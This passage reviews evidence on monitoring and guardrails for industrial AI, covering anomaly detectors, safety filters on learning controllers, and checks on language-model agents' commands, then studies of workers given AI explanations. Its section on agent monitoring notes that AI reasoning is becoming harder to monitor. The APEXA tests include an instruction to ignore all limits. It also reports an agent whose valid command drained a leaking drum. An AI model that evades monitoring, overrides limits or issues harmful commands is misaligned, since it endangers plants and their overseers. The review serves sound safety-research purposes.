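Error tracking needs outcomes, and the pump predictor's outcomes take 30 days to arrive. If the plant scores one forecast a day on the CUSUM chart above, it needs about 40 days to notice a shift of one standard deviation in the errors. The outcome of the first affected forecast arrives after 30 days, and the chart takes about ten more to respond. Cerqueira and colleagues call error tracking impractical when outcomes take long to arrive. The alternative is to monitor the inputs or the forecasts and assume that a change in them signals a loss of accuracy, but the example of the cheaper bearing shows that this assumption is unsafe.

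Some outcomes are never known. If the predictor flags a pump as likely to fail and the crew replaces it, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. Suppose the predictor flags 20 of a company's 200 pumps in one quarter, the crew replaces all 20, and 3 of the other 180 fail. The company knows that the predictor missed three failures, but not how many of the 20 flagged pumps would have failed. The predictor could therefore have caught anywhere from 0 of 3 failures to 20 of 23, or 87%.

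Retraining on such records can make the predictor worse. If the company records the 20 replaced pumps as "did not fail", the new model learns that high vibration is harmless. If the company records them as failures, every false alarm counts as a correct prediction.

The company can recover part of the missing information in several ways:

- The crew can measure the wear on the bearings it removes. A worn bearing supports the warning, although it does not show when the pump would have failed.
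- A workshop can run removed pumps until they fail. This takes time, and conditions on a test bench differ from those in the plant.
- Where a standby pump is ready and a failure would harm nobody, the company can leave a few randomly chosen pumps running despite the warning.

The last method gives the most direct evidence, but little of it. If four of five such pumps fail, the best estimate is that 80% of warnings are right, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99%.

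The inflow controller has less of this problem because the tank level responds within seconds. The problem returns when a guardrail intervenes, because after the safety filter has lowered the inflow, nobody sees what the original command would have done, though engineers can calculate it for a simple tank.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor checks the tank once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so this gives about 526 false alarms, or ten a week. If there are five real faults a year and the monitor detects 90% of them, it raises 4.5 correct alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

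4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 525.6) = 0.85%

or about one in 118. A perfect detection rate would raise it only to 0.94%. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one check in 117,000. Operators who find nothing wrong 117 times are unlikely to hurry the next time, and alarm overload has contributed to real accidents.

The calculation somewhat overstates the number of interruptions because false alarms cluster. One passing disturbance may set off ten checks in a row, which an operator would experience as a single interruption.

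Plants can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only after the monitor flags several checks in a row. If the errors were independent, requiring three flags would cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The errors cluster, so the real improvement is much smaller. Requiring three flags also delays the alarm by two minutes, during which the level in the tank can rise by 1.2 m.

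*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) used this approach on recorded data from an industrial control testbed. It reports few false alarms, but the detector caught only 57% of attacks on average, ranging from 35% to 80% depending on the data file. Detection also took longer because the method waits for sustained evidence before raising an alarm.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

At full inflow with nothing draining out, the tank rises from 5 m to 9 m in 400 seconds. The slower inlet valve takes 60 seconds to close, so an operator or an automatic system has to react within 340 seconds. If the fault begins just after a daily drift report, the tank overflows almost 24 hours before the next report.

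| Check | Time until it can raise an alarm | What it can help to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Range check on each reading | Seconds | A command based on an impossible level |
| CUSUM chart with one reading a minute, small shift | About 10 minutes | Damage from slow faults, such as a clogging filter |
| Daily or weekly drift test | Days | Long use of a model that no longer fits the plant |
| Scoring of 30-day forecasts | More than a month | Repeated bad forecasts |

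Only the first of these is fast enough for the tank. Plotting the CUSUM chart every second would cut its delay to about ten seconds, but with the same settings it would raise a false alarm about every eight minutes.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors for controllers that learn by trial and error, found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. The detector that best separated abnormal from normal operation took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, in runs that lasted 334 steps. When the fault was a delay in the controller's observations, it took 323 steps. The fastest detector needed only 73 steps for that fault, but it was barely better than guessing. One exception was when the behaviour of the process itself changed, where one detector was nearly as accurate as the best and much faster.

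The pump predictor is easier to monitor because a bearing usually wears out over weeks, so a daily check is soon enough. For the inflow controller, the trip and the safety filter have to enforce the 9 m limit, and monitoring can show whether they are intervening more often than before. If the filter normally averages two corrections a week, at random times, six or more in a week would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Such a week would be a good reason to check the last software update before the trip has to act.

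### Detection rates on industrial data

Most published results come from simulations, and they are too optimistic. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 anomaly detection methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a long-used simulation of a chemical plant, and on data from a real pilot distillation plant. The average F1 score was 0.859 in the simulation and 0.532 on the real data. No method exceeded 0.718 on any of the three real datasets.

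The simulation is also a weak test. Hartung and colleagues cite earlier work in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on it.

They give three reasons for the gap. Sensors in the pilot plant were 5 to 20 times noisier than in the simulation. Faults in the plant developed gradually, whereas the simulated ones started with a sudden step. And the plant's controllers hid the faults by compensating for them. If the tank springs a leak, for example, the inflow controller pumps more and the level stays at 5 m. The leak doesn't show in the level, so a monitor has to track the inflow as well.

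Even the real data make detection look easier than it is, because 25% to 41% of the test readings were anomalous. Suppose a detector flags 60% of anomalous readings and 20% of normal ones. If 30% of readings are anomalous, 56% of its flags are correct and its F1 score is 0.58, slightly above the pilot-plant average. If only 0.1% are anomalous, as in a plant that runs well, 0.3% of the detector's flags are correct.

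Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, fixed the false-alarm rate in advance, which makes the results more informative about practical use. At one reading every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. He took normal records from the Tennessee Eastman simulation and from a real test loop for liquid sodium, and altered them to imitate cyberattacks. The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged.

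| Alteration | Classical statistics, simulation | Classical statistics, sodium loop | Neural networks, simulation | Neural networks, sodium loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Small set-point changes that look like an operator's | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

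The neural networks never flagged more than 12% of altered readings on the real loop, though a few flagged readings can be enough to alert an operator. The ranking of the detectors was somewhat similar in the simulation and on the loop, but the detection rates were not. A supplier's detection rate from a simulation is therefore a poor guide to the rate at a particular plant.

Every detector missed the replayed readings because each had once been genuine. An attacker could replay an hour of steady readings from the tank while its level rises. Detecting this would require a separate source, such as a second level sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

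Blakely's results also show why a plant should combine different checks. One detector, which measures how fast each reading changes, did no better than chance at detecting a constant shift in a reading. It also rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a frozen sensor has no noise. Detectors that compare readings with normal values caught the frozen sensors easily. However, a level sensor stuck at 5 m still gives a normal value, so a check for missing noise would work better there.

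The two studies have different results for neural networks. In Hartung and colleagues' tests, the best deep-learning methods beat the best classical ones on all three real datasets, with an average F1 of 0.624 against 0.562. Hartung and colleagues tested 26 deep-learning methods and tuned them for each dataset, while Blakely tested two neural networks, tuned neither to a particular process and allowed far fewer false alarms. A plant with little time for tuning has good reason to start with the classical methods, which are also cheaper to run.

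Neither study settles how well these detectors work in production. Blakely tested them on a period that was also in their training data, and Hartung's team deliberately caused some of the faults. Better data are starting to appear in *NoBOOM*, a collection of datasets from real chemical processes that includes labelled records from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

### Monitoring language-model agents

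These methods suit language-model agents less well, because agents take many steps towards a goal and may take different steps each time. Agents can also drift without any change in the sensor data. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists memory, updates and changing workflows as causes. Of the 262 papers it reviewed on validating agents, only 14 dealt mainly with whether an agent remains valid over time. A plant can detect some of this drift by giving its agent the same test cases every week, several times each, and comparing the recommendations.

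Monitors for agents have to look at sequences of actions. Raising a tank's inflow or silencing an alarm for maintenance may be fine on its own, but an agent that does both within a minute needs to be stopped. Developers often have a second AI model review an agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A plant can still log every set point an agent changes, even if the agent's reasoning reveals little.

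## Experiments with guardrails on simulated plants and AI agents

In a simulated plant, researchers can run the same fault with and without a guardrail, count the violations in each run, and measure how much the guardrail reduces output or adds delay. A real plant's log shows how often the guardrail was triggered, but not what would have happened without it.

### Safety filters on learning controllers

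Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, using a reward for good results. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter on such a controller. The controller heats one bedroom, simulated using data from a research building in Switzerland. The power grid operator can ask the building to use, say, 30% less energy than usual for several hours. The filter tracks how much of the reduced energy budget is left and limits the heating valve so that the budget lasts. The table shows the results for one simulated month.

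| | Simple thermostat rule | Learning controller | Learning controller with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid requests met | Not designed for them | Not all | All |
| Energy | 134.6 kWh | 63.7 kWh | 69.0 kWh |
| Cost | 40.75 francs | 18.07 francs | 19.42 francs |
| Discomfort (degrees outside the comfort range × hours) | 97.1 | 100.6 | 103.6 |

The filter raised the cost by 7%, energy use by 8% and discomfort by 3%. Jüni and colleagues do not give the number of requests that the unfiltered controller missed, so it is hard to judge what benefit came with the extra cost. They say in the abstract that the filtered controller also did better on energy, but in these monthly figures it used more.

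An energy budget is unusually easy to guarantee because the filter needs only a meter and a clock, not a model of the room. The filter does not guarantee the room's temperature, which also depends on the weather.

Filters on other simulated tasks also protected only the limits their rules covered. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the filtered controller broke no protected limits on six control tasks, but it did break limits on speed, angle and rate for which the filter had no barrier. Controllers trained with a penalty for every violation broke none of these limits. On a simulated walking robot, the filtered controller broke even its one protected limit in 2.4% of steps, while a penalty-trained controller never did.

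The filter had a clearer advantage during training. On one drone task, where it covered every limit, the filter had 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13.8 for the penalty method. Fewer violations during training matter if a controller has to learn on real equipment.

Power grids are a harder test because an action that is safe now may not repair damage already done. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, added a safety shield to a controller for a simulated grid that loses a line. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and vetoes it if a line would overload. In 20 episodes of up to 200 steps, the controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 steps without the shield and 158 with it. Average peak line loading fell from 121% to 114% of the limit, so overloads still happened.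 After a veto the shield takes no action, which may not relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded.

A second controller, which plans at a higher level, survived all 200 steps behind the same shield, with a peak loading of 85%. The shield vetoed an average of 0.25 actions per episode, compared with about 24 for the first controller. On a larger grid, every controller survived to the end with or without a shield, so that test is a poor measure of the shield's effect on survival. All of Malik's results are weak evidence, because the paper still contains drafting notes about replacing its figures.

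Frequent vetoes can reduce a controller's performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) explains that a controller trained without its filter may keep trying unsafe actions. The paper proves that training with the filter in place produces the best controller that respects the limits, provided that the filter prevents every violation and restricts no more than necessary. On the tank, a controller trained this way would learn to work with the filter's reduced inflow near the limit. However, it might never learn to stay safe without the filter, and operators then could not safely remove it later.

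### Checks on a language-model agent's commands

Vyas and Mercangöz tested their language-model agents in 20 scenarios with one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a pressure sensor that reads low. Without an agent, the simulated plant stopped in 18 of them. They compared five ways of checking the agent's commands before the plant carried them out:

- **None:** the plant accepts any command that is in the right format and range.
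- **Judge:** a second call to the same language model reviews the proposal.
- **Simulation:** a copy of the plant predicts the next 30 minutes.
- **Rules:** fixed checks cover the agent's authority, its evidence and the required procedure, using the framework of Misra and colleagues.
- **Rules and simulation:** the proposal must pass the fixed checks and a 30-minute prediction.

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. In the first column of results, the agent could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other columns, it acted once per fault, and again only after a new serious alarm or pump failure.

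| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from the agent itself. The checks made a large difference only when the agent could act often or used the weakest model, and in both cases the judge made the results worse. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. They also caution that the rules may have helped Llama partly by prompting it to fill in a structured form, which steered it towards a usable command.

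A valid command can still be harmful. In one scenario, a drum that collects liquid was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the drum's level target. The controls then drained it faster, and the plant stopped after 23 minutes instead of 46. The simulation check selected a different response, which included lower throughput, and kept the plant running until the leak ended. A larger model may not solve this problem, because GPT-5 mini also proposed changes that drained a leaking drum in several extra trials, even with the relevant information in its prompt.

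*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off between rule-based and simulation-based checks. Rule-based checks take little computation and catch every violation that someone has encoded, but they do not predict how the process will develop. Simulations do, but they take much longer.

GPT-5 nano needed an average of 8 seconds per decision without a check, 28 with the rules and 118 with the simulation. Mistral, which ran on a local computer, needed 405 seconds with the simulation. These delays did not affect the number of stops, because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the plant's clock while the agent and the check were working. In a running plant, they could determine whether the plant stops. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant stopped about seven minutes later. Detecting such a failure took up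 to two minutes, which leaves about 300 seconds, so a 405-second decision would come too late. The slower checks probably look better in these results than they would in a real plant.

Some stops were not failures of the guardrail. In four scenarios the plant's condenser lost most of its cooling, and an offline search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. The right response in those scenarios is to call a person or shut the plant down in a controlled way, but the benchmark counts a shutdown as a stop.

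Simple range checks are much faster. *APEXA* (2026) put five fixed checks between language models and the motors of a synchrotron, a large X-ray research facility. The checks cover position limits, speed and how far a motor may move in one step. The paper tested four models on 50 dangerous scenarios each, including an instruction to ignore all limits, and reports 0 failures in 200 trials on a simulated motor controller. Ordinary code makes the decision, so the outcome barely depends on the model. The trials confirm that the code works as intended, but they cannot show that the limits are right.

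### Commands that arrive too late

A command can be correct when the AI chooses it but wrong by the time it arrives. Suppose an AI planner decides to restart a conveyor, and an operator pauses the line to clear a jam while the command is on its way. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks commands again just before they take effect, and tested it on software controllers (*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*).

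The experiment compared three ways to run the last check on a command from the AI. The first runs the check outside the controller, using a copy of the plant's state. The second runs it inside the controller, using the controller's own current state. The third does the same but also uses a version number that goes up whenever the state changes. The command carries the version number of the state on which the AI based its decision, and the controller refuses the command if the number has since changed.

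| Last check | Restarted a paused line | Restarted after a pause and resume |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the state | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| Controller's own state | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| Controller's own state and version number | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The copy lags a few milliseconds behind the controller, and a pause that falls in that gap goes unnoticed. The last column matters because, although the line is running again, somebody may have removed a part or changed a tool during the pause. D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros follow from the design. The more informative results are how often the other methods failed and how many valid commands the checks refused.

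The refusals depended on what the version number covered. When it changed with every variable in the controller, 60 changes a second blocked 37% of valid commands, and 300 a second blocked all of them. When it covered only whether the line was running, the controller refused none of 800 commands. Validation added little delay, taking about 6 milliseconds per command on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

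The researchers timed the pauses to fall within 200 milliseconds of the command, so the failure rate of about one in two does not predict how often commands would fail in a factory. They also analysed a real production log from a machine shop. Under most assumptions about when the AI makes its decisions, the machine's situation changed within a minute for less than 1% of decisions. For decisions that waited an hour, the figure was between 5% and 43%. Commands that wait for an operator's approval are therefore more exposed to such changes than those that take effect at once.

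Stop commands skip these checks. On the tank, "open the inlet valve" should wait for a final check, but "close the inlet valve" should not. The checks also miss changes made outside the system. If a technician shuts a valve by hand and nobody records it, neither the copy nor the version number changes.

### Upgrades to a robot's skills

The guardrails described so far check single commands, while the one in *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) checks new versions of a robot's skills, such as gripping, before the robot starts using them. A new version first passes compatibility checks and isolated tests. It then runs alongside the old version without controlling the robot (shadow deployment). After activation, a monitor can return the robot to the old version.

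This was tested on a simulated robot arm, with six rounds of upgrades and 15 random seeds. The table gives the averages for the last round.

| | No upgrades | Install every upgrade | Check upgrades first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

Qin and colleagues report that installing every upgrade raised task completion by 7.4 percentage points, while installing only the checked upgrades raised it by 1.9. That is about a quarter of the gain, although they say the checks preserve most of the benefit. The difference may be partly due to chance, so the true difference could be smaller. No unsafe activations occurred in 15 seeds, but if each seed counts as one trial, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

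The researchers planted the faulty upgrades themselves, mostly to match the problems their checks look for. The first screening still caught only 18 of 24, leaving the rest to later stages. Shadow deployment caught 40% of the detected regressions, including unstable retries that the isolated tests missed. The figures are not fully consistent, since another table lists unsafe activations without checks at 40%, based on five seeds.

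In this study, Qin and colleagues also tested the upgrade under conditions it had not been exposed to before activation, by adding sensor noise, delaying the actuators and changing the objects the arm handled. Returning to the old version restored safe operation in 78% to 82% of attempts under each condition. A robot that relies on this method therefore needs another safe state, such as a protective stop, for the roughly one in five attempts that fail.

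### Controller code written by AI

Engineers can also check an AI's work before it reaches the plant. If a language model writes the tank's control program, a formal verifier can check whether the program obeys a rule for every input in the verifier's model, not just a sample.

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the manufacturers Midea and KUKA that tests PLC programs drafted by a language model. The tool compiles and runs each program and returns any errors to the model. If the model edits the code, the checks it passed earlier no longer count. On 117 small programming tasks with seven language models, a separate formal checker passed an average of 72.6% of the tool's programs, compared with 63.9% of those from the best competing tool.

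A program passes if it satisfies at least 80% of the required properties. If the tank's program had to satisfy five, it could pass without closing the inlet valve at 8.4 m. A plant would need all the safety properties to hold.

In 65 further tasks, the new code had to work inside an existing plant project. The programs scored an average of 52.2 out of 100 for how well their outputs matched those of the reference programs, while the best competitor scored 31.4. Many programs that compile still behave wrongly. KUKA reports that AI assistance cuts development time by 45% in its internal projects, so plant operators have a strong reason to use such tools before they are reliable without review.

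Verification also depends on correct requirements, because a formal checker given a wrong limit will approve a program that enforces it. When PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks, they found that 43 had defects in the material used to judge the answers.

Returning the verifier's findings to the model seems to help a great deal. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), three formal verifiers checked AI-written code for safety-critical software, and each failure became an instruction for the next draft. All 15 runs on three case studies ended with fully verified code, while none of 30 single attempts did. A further comparison indicated that the gain came from the feedback itself and not just from the extra attempts.

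*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) used a solver to prove that AI-written control code satisfies three safety properties for all valid inputs, including that it never overshoots. Random tests covered the remaining requirements. The paper adds that verification tools for generated code need tests of their own.

These checks are done during development, so they need not slow the plant down, but their proofs cover only the program, not the equipment it controls.

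### The limits of simulated evidence

Simulation is useful for comparing designs under identical faults, including faults nobody would stage in a real plant. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a condenser loses cooling, a pump fails two minutes later and a drum starts leaking two minutes after that. The results cannot be read as a plant's accident rate. Seven stops in 20 chosen scenarios could mean one stop a year or one in a century, depending on how often such faults occur.

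The prediction checks of Vyas and Mercangöz and of Malik used the same simulator that stood in for the plant, so their process model was never wrong, an advantage that real guardrails lack. In Vyas and Mercangöz's tests, the predictions also started from the plant's true state, so a biased pressure sensor could cause errors in the ordinary controls but not in the simulation check.

Such a test can miss the danger of a slow inlet valve on the tank. If engineers simulate a valve that closes within the assumed 60 seconds, the Simplex switch passes every time. But if wear has slowed the real valve to 90 seconds, the level can rise by 0.9 m after the switch acts at 8.4 m, and reach 9.3 m. Simulation can reveal this weakness only if engineers think to try slower valves.

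Maintenance and people are harder to simulate. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, a simulated shift operator requests a reset every five minutes, without fail, once the faults are over. D'Agati and colleagues' operator is a script that pauses the line at a set time. Neither simulated operator forgets to recalibrate a sensor or switches off a guardrail because it gets in the way. A check that refused 37% of valid commands might work perfectly in a simulation for years, but a real crew under pressure to meet its production target would probably look for a way around it within days.

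## Experiments with workers and operators who are given explanations

Unlike the scripted operators in those simulations, real people overlook things, lose patience and sometimes trust an AI that is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations help factory inspectors, radiologists and people in simulated control rooms perform better.

### Heatmaps for inspectors at Siemens

The most direct evidence from industry comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, where workers inspect printed circuit boards. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly split one shift's workers into two groups. Every worker judged the same 200 pictures of boards, 28 of them defective, and could compare each with a picture of a faultless board. They also saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90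 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. One group also saw a heatmap highlighting the suspected defect. Both groups had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per board.

Of the 56 workers who took part, six ran out of time and the researchers excluded two for misbehaviour, such as approving every board. The other 48 made 9,600 assessments.

| | AI score only | AI score and heatmap | AI alone |
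|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. The heatmaps raised it by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow the workers down.

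The AI's own scores imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. The difference between overruling 96.9% and 86.4% of wrong predictions is therefore about half a board per worker. This difference is statistically significant but could be quite different with five other mistakes. Most of the heatmaps' benefit came from workers overruling fewer of the AI's correct predictions, about three with heatmaps compared with about 13 without.

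The heatmap group's average balanced accuracy was barely higher than that of the AI alone, although 73.1% of its members beat the AI. On average, members missed about two defects each, as many as the AI did. But they corrected nearly all of the AI's mistakes, so the AI must have flagged most of the defects they missed. Siemens could catch many of these by having a second inspector check every board on which worker and AI disagree, which would be seven or eight boards in 200.

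The experiment covers one shift, one factory and one visual task. One board in seven was defective, a higher rate than these workers normally see, and nobody had to stay alert for a whole working day. No group worked without AI, so the results do not show how well the workers would have done unaided.

### The same test with radiologists

Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed them. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without. The AI alone reached 82.2%.

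Radiologists with heatmaps and those without both found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI. Those with heatmaps followed the AI's correct predictions more often (82.1% against 72.4%), so they wrongly reported lesions in fewer healthy lungs (about 23% against 32%).

Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more of the AI's wrong predictions, overruling 50.8% of them, compared with 57.7% for those without. The AI again made only five mistakes, so the gap is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist. The paper reports no significance test for this gap, which may be due to chance. Still, the results don't suggest that explanations helped experts catch the AI's errors. If the AI is usually right, overall accuracy can rise even while people become worse at checking it.

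The two studies may differ because a worker can compare the highlighted spot on a circuit board with the same spot on a faultless board, whereas a radiologist has no picture of what the particular patient's lung should look like.

### Misplaced highlights and persuasive reasons

Heatmaps can also highlight the wrong place, even when the AI's verdict is correct. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments on this problem, which simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants had to decide whether moulds contained faulty bars. They always knew the AI's verdict, and in half of the experiment a box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers placed the boxes by hand so that they could control the errors.

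People were faster with the boxes, and more accurate when a box marked the real fault. When a box marked an intact bar and the fault was elsewhere, people searched the rest of the mould less, looked at the fault less often and made more mistakes. The effect varied widely between people. Müller and colleagues also cite mammography research in which such markings helped weaker readers but made the best readers worse.

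Tests outside industry have found similar problems. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including incorrect ones. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that AI predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation made a difference.

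Persuasive explanations from language models may make people less likely to outperform the AI they are using. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw a neutral explanation, but lower among those who saw one written to persuade.

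*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that feature-based explanations increased over-reliance, while example-based explanations improved decisions. For the tank's pump, an example-based explanation would show earlier pumps with similar readings and what the crew found when they opened them.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23).

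The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

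Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. They recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

These averages may not hold for newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears in an analysis of only the studies from 2022 and 2023. But a second meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and found the loss again. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI on its own.

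This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This need not contradict the null result of 2024, because when the AI performs better than the person, anything that makes people accept its answers more often raises their score, whether or not they check the answers. The finding is also only a correlation, and the authors' check of their AI agents' work covered just 30 papers per stage.

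A claim that AI "improves human performance" leaves out how well the AI performs alone. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of 87 studies that compared people with and without AI reported positive outcomes, but this does not show that the person added anything to the AI.

Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. The 2026 analysis links it to better results on both comparisons, though only three experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed in advance which parts each would handle. At Siemens, for instance, the AI could approve the boards with very high scores and leave the doubtful ones to the workers.

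### Operators in simulated control rooms

An operator has to follow a process that keeps changing, which is harder than judging a picture. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 48 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students. All of them had the plant's procedures on screen, and one of the two groups also had an AI panel that named the likely fault, listed the steps to take and often gave an exact setting.

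The plant had three faults, in order of difficulty: a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply, and a failed temperature controller that set off a flood of alarms. The table shows average times, apparently in seconds, for 21 people in each group.

| Fault | First step, without AI | First step, with AI | Corrective action, without AI | Corrective action, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
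| Pressure controller | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature controller | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI clearly sped up the first step for the two easier faults and the corrective action for the nitrogen fault. For the hardest fault, no difference was statistically significant, and overall performance was no better with AI.

When the researchers asked questions during the scenarios, the group with the AI panel also showed significantly lower situation awareness, meaning their grasp of the plant's present state and where it was heading. Yet in questionnaires afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about the same, so an operator may lose track of the process without noticing. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, because the panel gave both.

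Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe a guardrail in this panel. One AI model suggests an exact setting, and a second model based on the physics of the plant calculates a permitted range. If the setting is outside the range, the operator sees only the range. They also found that participants who deviated further from the AI's settings tended to have worse outcomes, though participants who were already struggling may have deviated more.

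Many participants hardly used the AI. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* how they watched 92 people use the simulator, one group of whom had the AI panel. Many in that group preferred the written procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they ran short of time. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. People stopped using the AI when it seemed to conflict with the procedures. They did not fully follow human advice either. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, and nobody did so exclusively.

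In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments with licensed crews on full nuclear plant simulators. Displays that showed what the automation was doing improved performance when the automation worked on single components, such as a controller or an interlock. The benefit did not appear when the automation carried out whole procedures, as an AI agent might.

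Other results are mixed. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used an automated system more accurately when they had more information about it, but that letting them choose how much information they saw brought no further benefit. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests of a prominent model for designing displays that provide such information, mostly on military decision aids. Performance improved as the model predicted in some tests but not in others, and the effects on workload and awareness were mostly weak. In the power sector, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, describe a tool for grid operators that they had tried with one person.

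### Conditions under which explanations helped

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions when they let people verify the AI's answer, but that they rarely do. The Siemens heatmaps made this possible by showing workers where to look. For the pump predictor, a planner can't verify much from "temperature 3, vibration 3", but a mechanic can check "vibration at the rear bearing has doubled since March" by measuring it. The explanation must also point to the right place, which depends on whether it accurately reflects how the model works.

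**Relevant expertise** made only a small difference to how much heatmaps helped in the Siemens task. When Senoner and colleagues gave the same task to laypeople recruited online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. The picture of a faultless board probably made up for some of the laypeople's missing expertise. Few tasks come with such a picture, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI combinations worked best where people alone were better than the AI.

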